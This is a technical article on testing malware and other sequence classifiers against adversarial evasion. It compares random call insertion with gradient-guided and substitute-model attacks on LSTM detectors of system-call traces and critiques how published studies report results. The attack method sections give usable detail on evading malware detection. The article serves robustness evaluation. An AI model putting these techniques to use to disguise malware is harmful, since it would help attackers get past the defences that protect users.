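# Random perturbation as a robustness test for sequence classifiers, and what it cannot show about gradient attacks

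## Sequence classifiers and the attacks used to test them

A sequence classifier is a model that assigns a label to an ordered string of discrete symbols, called tokens. The tokens may be the words of a film review, which the model labels "positive" or "negative". They may also be the bytes of a file or the requests a running program makes to its operating system, in which case the label is usually "malicious" or "benign". Sentiment models, spam filters and some antivirus products work this way.

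Sequence classifiers make ordinary mistakes, and they also make mistakes on inputs that someone has altered to fool them. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples, and an attack that produces them against a finished model an evasion attack. To find out how well a classifier withstands such inputs, a developer has to attack it, and some attacks take much more work than others. Random insertion takes the least. The tester adds random tokens at random positions and checks whether the label changes. A gradient attack takes more work because the attacker chooses each edit using the derivative of a model's output with respect to its input, which indicates the changes that would move the output fastest.

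### A detector that reads system calls

The running example comes from *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack*, in which Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2017) at Ben-Gurion University trained a set of malware detectors and then attacked them. In *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2019) tested defences for detectors of the same design.

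The input is an API call trace, an ordered record of the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting a process. The researchers ran each program for two minutes in Cuckoo Sandbox, an isolated environment for analysing malware, which monitors 314 types of call. The detector receives only the type of each call, not its arguments, so a request to write to a file is the same token whatever the program writes. Each token enters the model as a list of 314 numbers, all 0 except for a 1 that marks the type (a "one-hot" encoding).

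The model is a long short-term memory network (LSTM). It processes tokens in order and carries an internal state from one to the next, so earlier calls affect how it processes later ones. It outputs a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the input is to be malicious, and this score determines the label.

Traces average about 100,000 calls and sometimes contain millions, which is too much to train on at once. The researchers therefore cut each trace into windows of 140 calls, and the LSTM labels each window separately. If it labels any window malicious, the detector flags the whole trace. The researchers chose this rule to catch harmless programs with a small malicious part planted inside.

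Under this rule, an attacker has to turn every flagged window into an unflagged one, and an average trace has more than 700 windows. If a trace has ten flagged windows and an attack succeeds on each independently with probability 0.8, the whole trace gets through only about 11% of the time. Real windows are not independent, but an attack that works fairly often on single windows can still do badly on whole traces.

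The LSTM detector is accurate on unaltered inputs. Its 2017 accuracy was 98.26% on a test set of 36,000 traces, half of them malicious. The 2019 comparison of defences lists a lower figure, 91.81%, for the undefended classifier, perhaps because hardware limits forced the researchers to train on a smaller subset of the data.

### Why attackers insert calls

The attacker controls the program but has no access to the log in which the defender records the trace. The attacker can therefore change the trace only by changing what the program does, and the program must still do its job afterwards. Weiwei Hu and Ying Tan wrote in *Black-Box Attacks against RNN based Malware Detection Algorithms* (2017) that the basic reason for inserting calls is that removing one may stop the program from working. Altering a call is no safer, and Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2020), in the survey *Adversarial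 Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, give the example of turning a write request into a read request, which makes the program do something different.

Deletion is possible, but it does not scale because someone has to study each program by hand, as Rosenberg, Elovici and colleagues (2018) point out in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack Against Sequence-Based Malware Classifiers*. Adding calls that do not affect the program's work does scale. The threat model in *An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach*, by Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2025), also includes replacing a call with another that has a similar function. The attacks on the running example only insert calls.

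A window has a fixed length, so inserting a call pushes later calls back. Suppose a window held just five calls, A B C D E, and the attacker inserted X in third place. The window would become A B X C D, and E would become the first call of the next window. The trace keeps all its original calls in the same order, so the attacker cannot hide a suspicious call by pushing it out of a window; the LSTM will process it in the next one. However, two calls that used to share a window may end up in different ones.

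### Evasion rate and adversarial recall

The evasion rate is the share of originally detected malicious inputs that the classifier labels benign after the attack. Suppose a test set has 1,000 malicious traces and the classifier detects 950. If the attacker alters those 950 and the classifier then labels 190 of them benign, the evasion rate is 190/950, or 20%. The calculation excludes the 50 traces that the classifier missed before the attack. Counting them as successes would give 240/1,000, or 24%, and would attribute the classifier's ordinary errors to the attack.

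(The 2017 paper calls this quantity "attack effectiveness". Its printed formula joins the two conditions, detected before and benign after, with an "or", which would put every attack at 100% or above. The sentence that introduces the formula makes it plain that Rosenberg and colleagues meant "and".)

Adversarial recall, the complement of the evasion rate, is the share of attacked inputs that the classifier or its defence still catches. In the example it is 760/950, or 80%. If an added defence that looks for signs of tampering catches 95 of the 190 traces that evaded the classifier, adversarial recall rises to 855/950, or 90%, and the evasion rate falls to 10%. A defence that flagged every input would score 100%, so Rosenberg and colleagues also report accuracy and false positives on unaltered traces.

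### What the attacker knows

An evasion rate means little without a statement of what the attacker had to work with. The levels run roughly as follows.

| The attacker has | How the attacker chooses edits | Common name |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Draws tokens and positions at random | Random perturbation |
| The label | Tries edits and watches for the label to change | Decision-based attack |
| The score | Keeps the edits that lower the malicious score | Score-based attack |
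| A substitute model | Follows the gradient of an imitation of the target | Transfer attack |
| The model itself | Follows the target's own gradient | White-box attack |
| The model and its defence | Follows the gradient and works around the defence | Adaptive attack |

Sources use different names for these attacks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (NIST, 2025) puts score-based attacks under "black-box", the heading for attackers with little or no inside knowledge, whereas Rosenberg and colleagues call them "gray-box" in their survey. The survey also has a separate top level, "transparent-box", for an attacker who knows the defence as well as the model, a case NIST includes under "white-box". It is safer to check what information was used to choose the edits than to rely on the label.

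Even attacks with less access to the classifier can be strong. In the 2018 paper, Rosenberg and colleagues attacked the same kind of windowed call-sequence classifier and succeeded about 88% of the time when they could see only the predicted label, and about 98% when they could see the score. Their label-only attack inserts calls at random positions, choosing them either at random or from a generative model trained to imitate benign traces.

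A substitute model gives an outsider something close to inside knowledge of the target. In 2017 Rosenberg and colleagues asked the target detector to label 70 real traces, then trained a small network on those labels. They used the network's gradient to make synthetic inputs in the directions where its output changed most, asked the target to label those too, and trained again. The training set doubled from one round to the next, reaching 70 × 2⁵ = 2,240 inputs by the sixth. The substitute was a different kind of recurrent network from the target LSTM and had half as many hidden units, but its gradients still worked against the LSTM. Adversarial examples made for one model often fool another, a property called transferability. The same substitute gave evasion rates of only about 70% against three older kinds of classifier (a support vector machine, logistic regression and gradient boosted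 trees), whose decision boundaries differed more from its own.

Random insertion belongs at the top of the table, although it does make some use of the target's labels. In these experiments, the attacker keeps adding random calls to a window until the target labels it benign. The attacker uses the label only to decide when to stop, not to choose which calls to insert or where.

### One step of the gradient attack

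The gradient attack on the LSTM goes through the trace window by window. The attacker leaves a window alone if the detector already labels it benign, and otherwise repeats the following step.

First comes a position in the window, chosen at random. Rosenberg and colleagues give a practical reason for this: finding a better position would cost too much computation. The attacker then takes the derivative of the malicious score with respect to each input number and keeps only its sign. A plus means that raising that number would raise the malicious score, a minus that it would lower it. The derivative comes from the detector itself in the white-box version and from the substitute in the other. Finally the attacker compares all the call types that could go into the chosen position and inserts the one that best matches the wanted direction:

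$$a^{*}=\arg\min_{a\in D}\bigl\lVert \operatorname{sign}(w-w_{a})-\operatorname{sign}(J(w))\bigr\rVert$$

Here *D* is the set of call types, *w* is the window before the insertion, *w*ₐ is the window after inserting type *a*, and *J*(*w*) is the derivative of the malicious score. The formula subtracts the new window from the old one because the attacker wants to move against the gradient. Where the derivative is positive, the new window should have a smaller number than the old one.

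For example, suppose there are three call types, A, B and C, and the attack inserts a call at position 2 of the window A A B. Suppose also that the derivative at that position is positive for A and B and negative for C, so the wanted changes have the opposite signs. Inserting another A changes nothing at position 2 and leaves a squared distance of 3 from the wanted signs. Inserting B gives 5 because it raises B's entry, which should fall. Inserting C gives 1, the smallest distance, so the attack selects C. The window becomes A C A, and the old B moves to the next window.

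The attacker then queries the target for a new label. If the label is "benign", the attacker stops modifying this window. If it is still "malicious", the attacker picks another random position and repeats the process, up to a cap of 93 inserted calls per window. If the label has not changed by then, the attack on that trace has failed.

### Why the gradient is only a rough guide

The sign method goes back to Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), who used it to replace words in film reviews in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*. An attacker can darken a pixel very slightly, and for very small changes the gradient accurately predicts the model's response, but replacement words must come from a finite dictionary. The attacker therefore finds the ideal direction of change and picks the real word closest to it. Papernot and colleagues call this a heuristic,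 but changing about 9 words in reviews that averaged 71 was enough to get every review in their training set misclassified.

Call types are at least as difficult to handle with derivatives as words, because a write request cannot be changed by a small amount such as 0.001. Inserting a call changes some inputs from 0 to 1 and others from 1 to 0, and these changes are far too large for a derivative to predict their effect reliably.

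The formula uses only the signs of the derivatives, not their sizes. In the miniature example, a fourth call type with a barely negative derivative would tie with C, even if C lowered the score a hundred times faster. The formula also gives no control over the shift. Rosenberg and colleagues compare whole windows because an insertion moves every later call along by one place, and they say this comparison takes the aggregated impact into account. But the later calls move in the same way whichever type the attacker inserts, so they add the same amount to every candidate's distance and cannot affect which candidate wins.

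Some attackers make up for part of this by testing candidate replacements on the model. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the gradient only to shortlist 50 replacement tokens at each randomly chosen position. It then runs the model on the shortlisted tokens and keeps the best one if it increases the model's error. For each accepted replacement, it also makes a control with a random token in the same position. The six models tested predict text and give no malicious or benign label, so there is no evasion rate to report, but the guided replacements disrupted the output more than the random ones in all six.

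### The gap on the undefended detector

Rosenberg and colleagues built their random insertion attack by changing one line of the gradient attack, so that it inserts a randomly drawn call type instead of the one that best fits the gradient. Both attacks choose the position at random and use the same cap and stopping rule.

Against the undefended LSTM, the gradient attack had an evasion rate of 99.99% with a substitute model and 100% with the detector's own gradient. Random insertion averaged 22.97% over five runs, although it added far more calls. The gap depends on the classifier. For a plain feed-forward network in the 2017 experiments, Rosenberg and colleagues report evasion rates of 95.66% for the gradient attack and 50.29% for random changes.

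The undefended detector catches about 77% of attacked traces when the attack picks call types at random, but practically none when the attack uses a crude gradient just to pick them. A developer who ran only the random test would measure the 77% recall and miss the failure under the gradient attack.

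## Running a random insertion test

Developers run the random test anyway, mostly because it takes little computation. Each insertion requires a random draw and one prediction from the model. The gradient attack takes more, especially when the attacker has to train a substitute model first. In their 2018 paper on query-efficient attacks, Rosenberg and colleagues reported that the substitute route took about 2,258 queries to the target model, nearly all of them to train the substitute. They compared it with random variants limited to 200 queries.

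### Models that have no gradient

The test also runs on models without gradients. In *A Transferable and Automatic Tuning of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lavie, Shabtai and Katz (2022) used such a test to compare their phishing detector, CETRA, with ensembles. CETRA uses reinforcement learning to choose which of five smaller detectors to consult before labeling a web page. Each detector gives the page a score between 0 and 1, and the ensembles combine these scores by methods such as voting or decision trees. The researchers could attack CETRA with gradients but could not do the same to the ensembles, so they applied the same random perturbation to both, adding a fixed budget to each score or subtracting it.

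The test used 10,000 phishing pages and averaged the results of three runs. At a budget of 0.5, the random attack evaded CETRA in 2.3% of attempts, and a gradient attack with the same budget did so in 5.5%. The ensembles failed in almost 20% of random attempts at a budget of 0.25 and in every random attempt at 0.5.

The comparison is rough because the attack changes detector scores, not the page itself, and assumes that an attacker can produce any score at will. The recipe is also incomplete. Suppose an ensemble averages five scores of 0.9 and labels anything above 0.5 as phishing. If each score independently goes up or down by 0.5, the average falls far enough only when all five go down, which happens once in 32 draws. A rate of 100% suggests that all five scores moved together, the attacker had many tries, or these ensembles combined their scores in some other way, and the description fits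 any of these.

A model without a gradient is still vulnerable to an attacker who has a substitute model. A random forest, which is a vote among decision trees, has no useful gradient, but Rosenberg and colleagues reported in 2018 that the substitute attack evaded one 99.44% of the time.

### The steps in order

In the 2019 defence study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the random test follows the loop of the gradient attack, with a randomly drawn call type in place of the one that best fits the gradient:

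1. Keep the malicious traces that the detector catches and set the others aside.
2. Go through each trace window by window, leaving alone any window that the detector labels "benign".
3. In a flagged window, insert a random call type at a random position.
4. Run the detector on the changed window. If the label is now "benign", go on to the next window. Otherwise insert another call, up to 93 per window.
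5. Count the trace as an evasion if every window ends up benign, and as caught if any window reaches the cap and is still malicious.
6. Divide the evasions by the number of traces kept at the start. Repeat everything with new random numbers and average the results.

The tester checks each window's label after every insertion, up to 93 times, and keeps the first success, so the test is not wholly blind.

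These steps edit recorded traces, so they test only the classifier. A program can behave differently each time it runs, and Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024) warn in *Tarallo* that changes worked out for one recording of a malware sample may fail on the next. The evasion rate for edited traces may therefore differ from the rate for modified programs.

### What to draw, and from where

The sandbox in the running example records 314 call types, while Windows has several thousand. A type that the sandbox does not record never reaches the model. If a tester drew uniformly from 3,140 types, including the 314 recorded ones, nine insertions in ten would do nothing, and under a cap of 93 insertions only about nine would reach the model. Rosenberg and colleagues observed in 2018 that unrecorded types lengthened the trace and used up queries without helping the attack. They settled on 312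 types, omitting two that would always disrupt the program. Too small a vocabulary also weakens the test, because it leaves out tokens that might have changed the label.

Uniform draws give every token type the same chance, including those that ordinary programs hardly ever use, so the inserted noise resembles no real software. A tester can instead favour tokens that are common in benign inputs, which can change the result a great deal. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) tested both approaches, although its classifier reads import lists, which are unordered lists of the operating-system functions a program file declares it will use. The classifier labelled 14.7% of the malware benign when the researchers added 50 functions drawn uniformly, and 50.5% when they added the 50 functions most common in a chosen category of harmless software.

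Both percentages include the roughly 12.5% of malware files that the classifier missed before anyone changed them. Assuming those files stayed missed, uniform additions let only about 2.4% of the files originally caught evade detection, while the popular functions let about 43% through. Counting the files already missed makes the uniform attack look six times as effective as it was.

For call traces, Rosenberg and colleagues took the tokens to insert from their generator of benign-like traces. If the random position was the 30th, they inserted the 30th call from the generated trace. An attacker who does this knows something about benign software, but knows only the label that the classifier outputs.

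### Where to insert

Both studies of the LSTM draw positions uniformly. This sounds like a neutral choice, but position determines how much of the window changes. Consider 93 insertions into a window of 140 calls. If all of them go in at the very front, only the first 47 original calls remain in the window. If all go in at the last place, each new call pushes out the previous one and 139 original calls remain. With uniform positions, each place in the window has a 139/140 chance of still holding an older call after one insertion, so the expected number of original calls left after 93 is

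$$140\times\left(\tfrac{139}{140}\right)^{93}\approx 72.$$

About half the window is then new.

The tester's windows do not have to be the same length as the detector's. When Rosenberg and colleagues attacked in windows of 100 calls instead of 140, the success rate of their benign-like attack fell from 87.96% to 87.94%.

They also considered whether the shift alone might explain the evasions. They thought not, because a classifier with windows of 100 calls is almost as accurate as one with 140 (96.76% against 97.61%). The comparison shows that 100 calls hold enough information for a classifier trained on windows of that length, but not how a classifier trained on windows of 140 reacts when the calls move.

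### How much to insert, and when to stop

A larger cap on insertions makes evasion easier. Digregorio and colleagues inserted random calls into 2,708 malware traces that had been caught by a newer detector, which combines convolutional layers with a bidirectional LSTM. The attack succeeded on 26.7% of the traces when it could add up to 20% more calls, on 36.7% with a cap of 50%, and on 70.2% with a cap of 70%. On a second set of 2,000 traces, the success rates were 26.4%, 36.3% and 71.9%. Going from 50% to 70% raised the rate far more than going from 20% to 50%, so a result at one cap is a poor guide to the result at another. Studies also measure the inserted fraction in different ways, so each percentage needs a definition.

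The stopping rule also affects the measured evasion rate. In a one-shot test, the tester inserts a fixed number of tokens and runs the classifier once, as in the import-list experiment. In a stop-on-success test, the tester checks after every insertion and stops at the first evasion. For example, if a window counts as malicious above a score of 0.5, its score might dip to 0.48 after the 12th insertion but return to 0.70 by the 93rd. With a limit of 93 insertions, only the stop-on-success test counts an evasion. For a single window and the same random draws, a stop-on-success test can never give a lower evasion rate than a one-shot test at the limit, because it also checks at the limit if it hasn't already succeeded.

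A tester who copies a published algorithm should check this rule in particular. Rosenberg and colleagues explain in their 2018 paper that insertion continues until the label turns benign or the number of calls reaches the cap, but the loop condition in their printed algorithm uses "or" where that explanation requires "and". As printed, the one-at-a-time version would stop only when the label was benign *and* the window was full.

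### Draws, runs and seeds

One run of the procedure applies one sequence of random insertions to each file. A tester can also restart from the original file with another sequence and count the file as evading the classifier if any attempt succeeds. This is a stronger attack than a single attempt, so its result should have a different name.

"Run" is also ambiguous. It may mean trying new random insertions against the same trained model, or training the model again. *Learning to Look Benign* repeated its whole pipeline 20 times, including the training of the classifier. The evasion rate of its uniform attack had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between runs. But the classifier's recall varied by the same amount before anything was inserted, so this spread doesn't measure the variation caused by the random choice of insertions.

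To measure how much the results depend on the random insertions, a tester can keep the model and files fixed and change only the seed, the number that starts the random generator. Publishing the seeds along with the code and its library versions lets others reproduce the same insertions.

### How much "random" can cover

The 2018 paper by Rosenberg and colleagues illustrates these choices best because it tests combinations of three of them on the same kind of LSTM: where the calls come from, whether the attacker has only the label or also the score, and whether the attacker adds calls one at a time or in a large batch.

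In the batch version, the attacker fills a window with up to 70 new calls before checking the label. If the window evades detection, the attacker removes inserted calls at random, half at a time, to find how few are enough. The table gives the evasion rates with a limit of 200 queries, averaged over five runs.

| Source of the inserted calls | Label only, one at a time | Label only, batch then prune | Score, one at a time | Score, batch then prune |
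|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random call types | 21.25% | 42.25% | 67.59% | 79.71% |
| Generator of benign-like traces | 44.24% | 87.96% | 82.70% | 97.53% |

The plain test, which inserts random types of calls one at a time, gives 21.25%. This is close to the 22.97% in the 2019 study, which used a higher cap and no query limit. Inserting calls in batches doubles the rate, and so does using benign-like calls. An attacker who does both reaches 87.96% without using a gradient or a score.

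Pruning only removes calls from a window that already evades detection, so it cannot produce a new evasion, and the gain has to come from the batch. For the reason given above, a single batch of 70 is no more likely to evade detection than 70 separate insertions with a check after each, but it uses fewer queries. The attacker can test 70 new calls with one query and, if the window is still classified as malicious, insert more. The doubled rate may therefore come largely from having more tries per file. This is a guess, because Rosenberg and colleagues do not separate out this effect. For the one-at-a-time attack, going from 100 to 200 queries raised the rate only from 19.86% to 21.25%.

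The score columns report a different kind of attack. With random call types, the attacker draws the positions once and then searches for types that lower the malicious score. The search is a simple evolutionary algorithm that keeps the better of two candidates, changes it at random and repeats. With benign-like calls, the generator supplies the types and the attacker searches for positions that lower the score.

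Rosenberg and colleagues list the 67.59% and 79.71% under "random perturbation", but the score guides the choice of calls, so neither figure measures random insertion. The same heading includes search methods borrowed from work on images. One of these estimates slopes from small changes to the input, which call types do not allow. It reached only 2.73% one call at a time, far below plain random insertion. Excluding the gradient attack included for comparison, results under this heading range from 2.73% to 79.71%, all against the same detector with the same query limit.

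Even the paper's own comparison of generators seems to mix settings. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the experiment as using batches and pruning, and they report 21.25% for random calls and 89.39% for the best generator, a gap of 68 points. But 21.25% is the one-at-a-time figure. When both use batches, the main results are 42.25% for random calls and 87.96% for the best generator, a gap of 46 points.

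Papers that reuse the attack tend to omit details like these. *A Practical Adversarial Attack against Sequence-based Deep Learning Malware Classifiers* (2025) includes the label-only attack as a baseline and reports an average success rate of 16.7% against four detectors on ADFA-LD, a public collection of Linux system call traces. It describes the baseline as inserting "random behaviors or behaviors from the benign sequence". On the LSTM above, those two options had success rates of 21% and 44%, or 42% and 88% with batches. The paper attributes the low rate to the randomness of the insertions, which may be right, but readers cannot tell which version of the attack produced it.

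### The sampling error of the measured rate

Even a fully specified test gives only an estimate, because it uses a limited number of files. If the files succeed or fail independently of one another, the standard error of an evasion rate *p* measured on *n* files is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For the undefended LSTM in the 2019 study, *p* is 0.2297, but *n* is less clear. The 22.97% could come from the full test set, which had 18,000 malicious traces, or from the smaller subset that Rosenberg and colleagues also describe, which had 3,000.

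With *n* = 3,000, the standard error is 0.77 percentage points, and the 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) runs from about 21.5% to 24.5%. With *n* = 18,000, the standard error is 0.31 points and the interval is about 22.4% to 23.6%. Strictly, *n* should count only the traces that the detector caught before the attack. The study's accuracy and false positive rate imply that it caught about 85% of the malware, or roughly 2,500 of 3,000 traces. Using that smaller count widens the margin from 1.5 points to 1.6.

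Both intervals are far below the gradient attack's 99.99%, so sampling error can't explain the difference. Sampling error matters more when a developer compares two defences whose recall differs by a point, or when the test set is small. With 100 files, the margin around the same rate would be about 8 points either way.

The independence assumption is weak for malware, because files from one family share code and probably tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the 3,000 files came from 100 families of 30, with a correlation of 0.1 between the outcomes of files in the same family. The variance would be 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9 times as large, and the margin would grow from 1.5 points to about 3. A tester can allow for this by resampling whole families instead of single files when calculating the interval.

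### Five runs and one file

The benefit of averaging over five runs depends on how the successes are spread across the files. If the same files evade detection every time, the margin for 3,000 files stays at 1.5 points. If every file has the same 23% chance on each fresh draw, five runs are as good as five times as many files, and the margin shrinks to about 0.7 points. Extra runs cannot correct for an unrepresentative set of files.

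The average also conceals a second quantity, the share of files that evade detection in at least one of the five runs. Three imaginary test sets have the same average of 22.97%:

- In one, the same 22.97% of files succeed in every run. The share that succeeds at least once is also 22.97%.
- In another, half the files never succeed and the other half succeed about 46% of the time. About 48% succeed at least once.
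- In the last, every file has a 22.97% chance in each run, independently. The share that succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.7703⁵, or about 73%.

If the runs are independent draws against the same model, the true share should lie between 23% and 73%, allowing for sampling error. The average cannot narrow this range, and where the share falls within it matters when an attacker can try again.

### What to report

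Someone who reads the result should be able to run the same test. That takes more than the words "random perturbation" and a percentage. A report of the test should state:

- how many malicious inputs the classifier caught before the attack, and how many of those it then missed;
- whether the tester edited recorded sequences or changed the programs and ran them again;
- which tokens the tester could insert, whether the classifier receives all of them, and with what probabilities the tester drew them;
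- how the tester chose positions and treated window boundaries;
- the cap on insertions and the number actually made, with a definition of any percentage;
- when the tester checked the label, whether a score influenced any choice, and the query limit;
- how many fresh tries each file had, and what changed from one run to the next;
- the average rate with its interval, and the share of files that evaded detection at least once.

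The 2019 study does better than most on this list. It reports the window length, the vocabulary, how positions were chosen, the cap and the stopping rule, and it says that the random figure is an average of five runs. The size of the test set is somewhat unclear, and the study omits both the spread between runs and the number of files that succeeded at least once. A file-by-file count of successes over the five runs would have supplied both with almost no extra work.

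## Comparing the size of perturbations across attacks

Rosenberg and colleagues' 2019 defence study gives an unreliable figure for the relative size of random and gradient attacks. They wrote that random insertion added "10,000 times more API calls" than the gradient attack, yet evaded detection much less often. To see why the figure is unreliable, we need to look at how papers measure the size of an attack.

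### What 70 added calls amount to

Suppose an attacker inserts 70 calls into a stretch of 140. The size of this change depends on the measure.

| Measure | Size |
|---|---|
| Added calls over original length | 70/140 = 50% |
| Added calls over new length | 70/210 = 33% |
| Share of a fixed 140-call window, if all the new calls stay in it | 70/140 = 50% |
| Share of the same window with random positions, on average | about 55/140 = 39% |
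| Added calls over a whole trace of 100,000 | 0.07% |
| Edit distance between the original and lengthened sequences | 70 |

The LSTM never receives all 210 calls together, because 70 of them move to the next window. When the new calls are placed at random positions, some of them are among those 70, and on average about 85 original calls and 55 new ones remain in the first window.

The overflow matters when the next window is also flagged. In their 2018 paper on query-efficient attacks, Rosenberg and colleagues capped the attack at 70 added calls per window and wrote that this limited the overhead to 50% in the worst case, "per window and thus per sample". That limit holds for one window, but the overhead for a whole trace can reach 100%. If every window of the lengthened trace contains 70 new calls, half of all its calls are new, so the trace has doubled in length. By the same reasoning,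 the 2019 cap of 93 calls per window allows up to 93 new calls for every 47 original ones, an overhead of 198%.

### What each measure leaves out

A percentage overhead doesn't show how many edits an attack made. A case study in *A Practical Adversarial Attack against Sequence-based Deep Learning Malware Classifiers* added four calls to a trace of seven, an overhead of 57%. Adding four calls to a trace of 100,000 would be an overhead of 0.004%.

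Edit distance does not require choosing a denominator. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, built a defence for byte classifiers based on this measure. They argue that it is a reasonable proxy for the attacker's effort when an attack makes one small local edit after another, because the distance then grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

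For an attack that only inserts calls, the edit distance between the two full traces is the number of insertions. The distance between two versions of a fixed window can be larger. If 70 new calls fill the last 70 places of the window, the change takes 70 substitutions. If the new calls go in at the front, the remaining original calls move by 70 places, and the distance is 140 unless some calls happen to match. A tester who measured windows would conclude that the second attack was twice as large, although both added the same number of calls to the program.

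Edit distance also gives every edit the same price, whatever it does. Moving a block of bytes to another part of a file can cost as much as deleting the block and writing a new one. The five published attacks that Huang and colleagues tested had median distances ranging from 17 bytes to 2.10 megabytes. Against an undefended byte classifier, on one of their two data sets, the smallest attack evaded detection for 0.6% of files and the largest for 99.2%. In between, size was a poor guide. An attack with a median distance of 17.2 kilobytes succeeded on 73.8% of files when it could use the classifier's gradient, and one with 34.7 kilobytes succeeded on 57.9%. Without the gradient, the 17.2-kilobyte attack managed 0.8%. (The paper lists a single distance for both versions, so the weaker one may also have made smaller changes.)

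Counting changed bytes is simpler still. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) used this count in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, a study of Magika, a model that identifies file types so that Gmail can send each attachment to the right malware scanner. They doubt that the count is the best measure. Changes to a picture or a sentence should be small so that a person would still give it the original label, and so that people who look at it are less likely to notice the change. Neither reason applies to a malicious file, which either does harm when it runs or does not.

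They still report success against the number of bytes changed, partly because a classifier that fails after very few changes is fragile, and partly because the count helps compare defences. Changing 13 bytes fooled the undefended model in 90% of cases, while with their defence a well-resourced attacker needed 50 bytes to reach 20%. The count works here because the attack overwrites bytes in place. A position-by-position count would be misleading for insertions, because one byte added at the start of a file shifts all the others, so nearly every position may differ even though the edit distance is one.

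Queries measure a different kind of effort. In the 2018 paper, the label-only batch attack on the LSTM used an average of 142.9 queries per file with benign-like calls and 169.9 with random ones, far fewer than the gradient attack's 2,258.4. But all except 18.4 of those went into training the substitute. An attacker who reused the substitute for *N* files would need an average of

$$18.4+\frac{2240}{N}$$

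queries per file, which drops below 142.9 once *N* reaches 18. Rosenberg and colleagues reject this way of counting. An attacker usually wants to disguise one program, they argue, and an online service may block anyone who sends thousands of queries in a short time. That is a fair point about such services, but it does not help a defender whose attacker has a copy of the model and needs no queries to the service at all. Query counts also leave out the attacker's own computing, including every gradient calculation.

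The same paper describes its 50% cap as a limit on run-time overhead. This assumes that added calls take as long, on average, as the original ones. Some calls return almost immediately and others wait for a disk or a network, so 50% more calls could increase the run time by much less than 50%, or by more. Measuring the overhead would require timing the altered program.

### Caps and spending

A budget cap is the largest perturbation that an attack may make. Its budget spend is what it actually used. The attacks in the 2019 study share a cap of 93 insertions per window, which the paper gives as 66.67% and calls "very permissive". (It is 66.4%, and the formula in the printed algorithm rounds up to 94.)

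The attacks use very different amounts of this shared cap. The gradient attack usually succeeds quickly and stops. Random insertion fails on about 77% of traces, and in each failure some window receives all 93 insertions, so its total is large mostly because it fails.

A rough calculation supports this. If each trace had one flagged window, the failures alone would bring the average addition to 0.7703 × 93/140, or 51% of a window, and the successes would add a little more. The 2019 study reports in one place that random insertion adds 50% more calls and in another that it adds "more than 50%" on average. Both figures are about right for an average over all attempts.

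Leaving out the failures lowers the average number of insertions. Suppose ten files have one flagged window each and the cap is 93 insertions. Random insertion evades detection on three files, after 8, 40 and 85 insertions, and fails on the other seven. The average is 44 insertions for the successes and 78 for all ten files, counting each failure as 93. If the tester lowers the cap to 50, the attack no longer succeeds on the file that needed 85 insertions, so the average for successes drops to 24 even though the attack evades detection on fewer files.

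In their 2017 attack paper, Rosenberg and colleagues defined overhead as an average over successful attacks only. Leaving out failures hardly matters for a gradient attack that succeeds 99.99% of the time, but it can hide most of the perturbation added by an attack that usually fails.

The 2018 paper may have this problem, because its formula for overhead does not specify whether failed attempts count. For random call types, it reports a success rate of 21.25% and an overhead of 27.94%, with a cap of 50%. If every failed attempt filled a window to the cap, the failures alone would contribute 39 percentage points to the average, more than the reported overhead. Either the average omits failures or something else lowers it, such as windows that the attack never changed. The same table lists an overhead of 12.82% for the best generator of benign-like calls, but the difference between the two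 overheads is hard to interpret without knowing whether failures were counted. Pruning complicates the comparison further, because if an attack removes unneeded calls after it succeeds, the reported change is smaller than the one that first evaded the classifier.

A graph that counts only successful attacks can have the same bias as an average over them. *PhantomCall* (2026) compares search methods by plotting the share of successfully disguised malware samples that needed no more than a given number of changes. At one setting, 34.6% of the successes from simulated annealing, a search that sometimes accepts a worse step, needed only one change, compared with 23.3% of those from a greedy search. This is good evidence about how quickly each method succeeds when it succeeds, but every such curve ends at 100%, however often the attack failed. If annealing eventually succeeded on 60% of all files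 and greedy search on 90% (invented figures), one change would be enough for about 21% of all files with either method.

A cap can also overstate how far an attack was able to move the input. *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (2026) tests attacks that make small numerical changes to a detector's inputs. In one experiment with the cap fixed at 0.2, increasing the number of steps from 10 to 50 raised the success rate from 19.91% to 92.99%. The settings suggest that 10 steps were too few to reach the cap. If the listed step size of 0.005 is on the same scale as the cap, 10 steps can cover at most 0.05, a quarter of the distance allowed. Comparing the 10-step version with another attack "at the same cap" would then be uneven if the other attack could use the full distance.

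### The claim of 10,000 times more calls

According to the 2019 study, random insertion increases the number of calls by 50%, and the gradient attack increases it by 0.0005%. The first increase is 100,000 times the second, not 10,000 times as the study claims.

The smaller percentage, 0.0005%, is also for a different classifier. The 2019 study cites the 2017 paper for it, but that paper gives it as the overhead for a convolutional network and lists 0.0017% for the LSTM. The 2018 paper repeats the LSTM result for comparison, with the same success rate of 99.99%, but gives the overhead as 0.017%.

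| Gradient attack overhead | Average trace length in the same paper | Implied calls per trace | Ratio to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005% (2017 paper, convolutional network) | 100,000 | 0.5 | 100,000 |
| 0.0017% (2017 paper, LSTM) | 100,000 | 1.7 | about 29,000 |
| 0.017% (2018 paper, LSTM) | 10,000 | 1.7 | about 2,900 |

The average trace length explains the tenfold change. The two attack papers use the same data set, but the 2017 paper gives an average of about 100,000 calls per trace and the 2018 paper gives about 10,000. The overheads of the other classifiers also grow by a factor of ten, while their success rates stay the same to two decimal places. The one exception is the convolutional network, whose row in the later table seems to contain ten times the overhead of a different network. Rosenberg and colleagues seem to have corrected the average length and rescaled the old results,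 although the 2018 paper does not mention a correction. If 10,000 is right, an average trace has about 71 windows, not 714.

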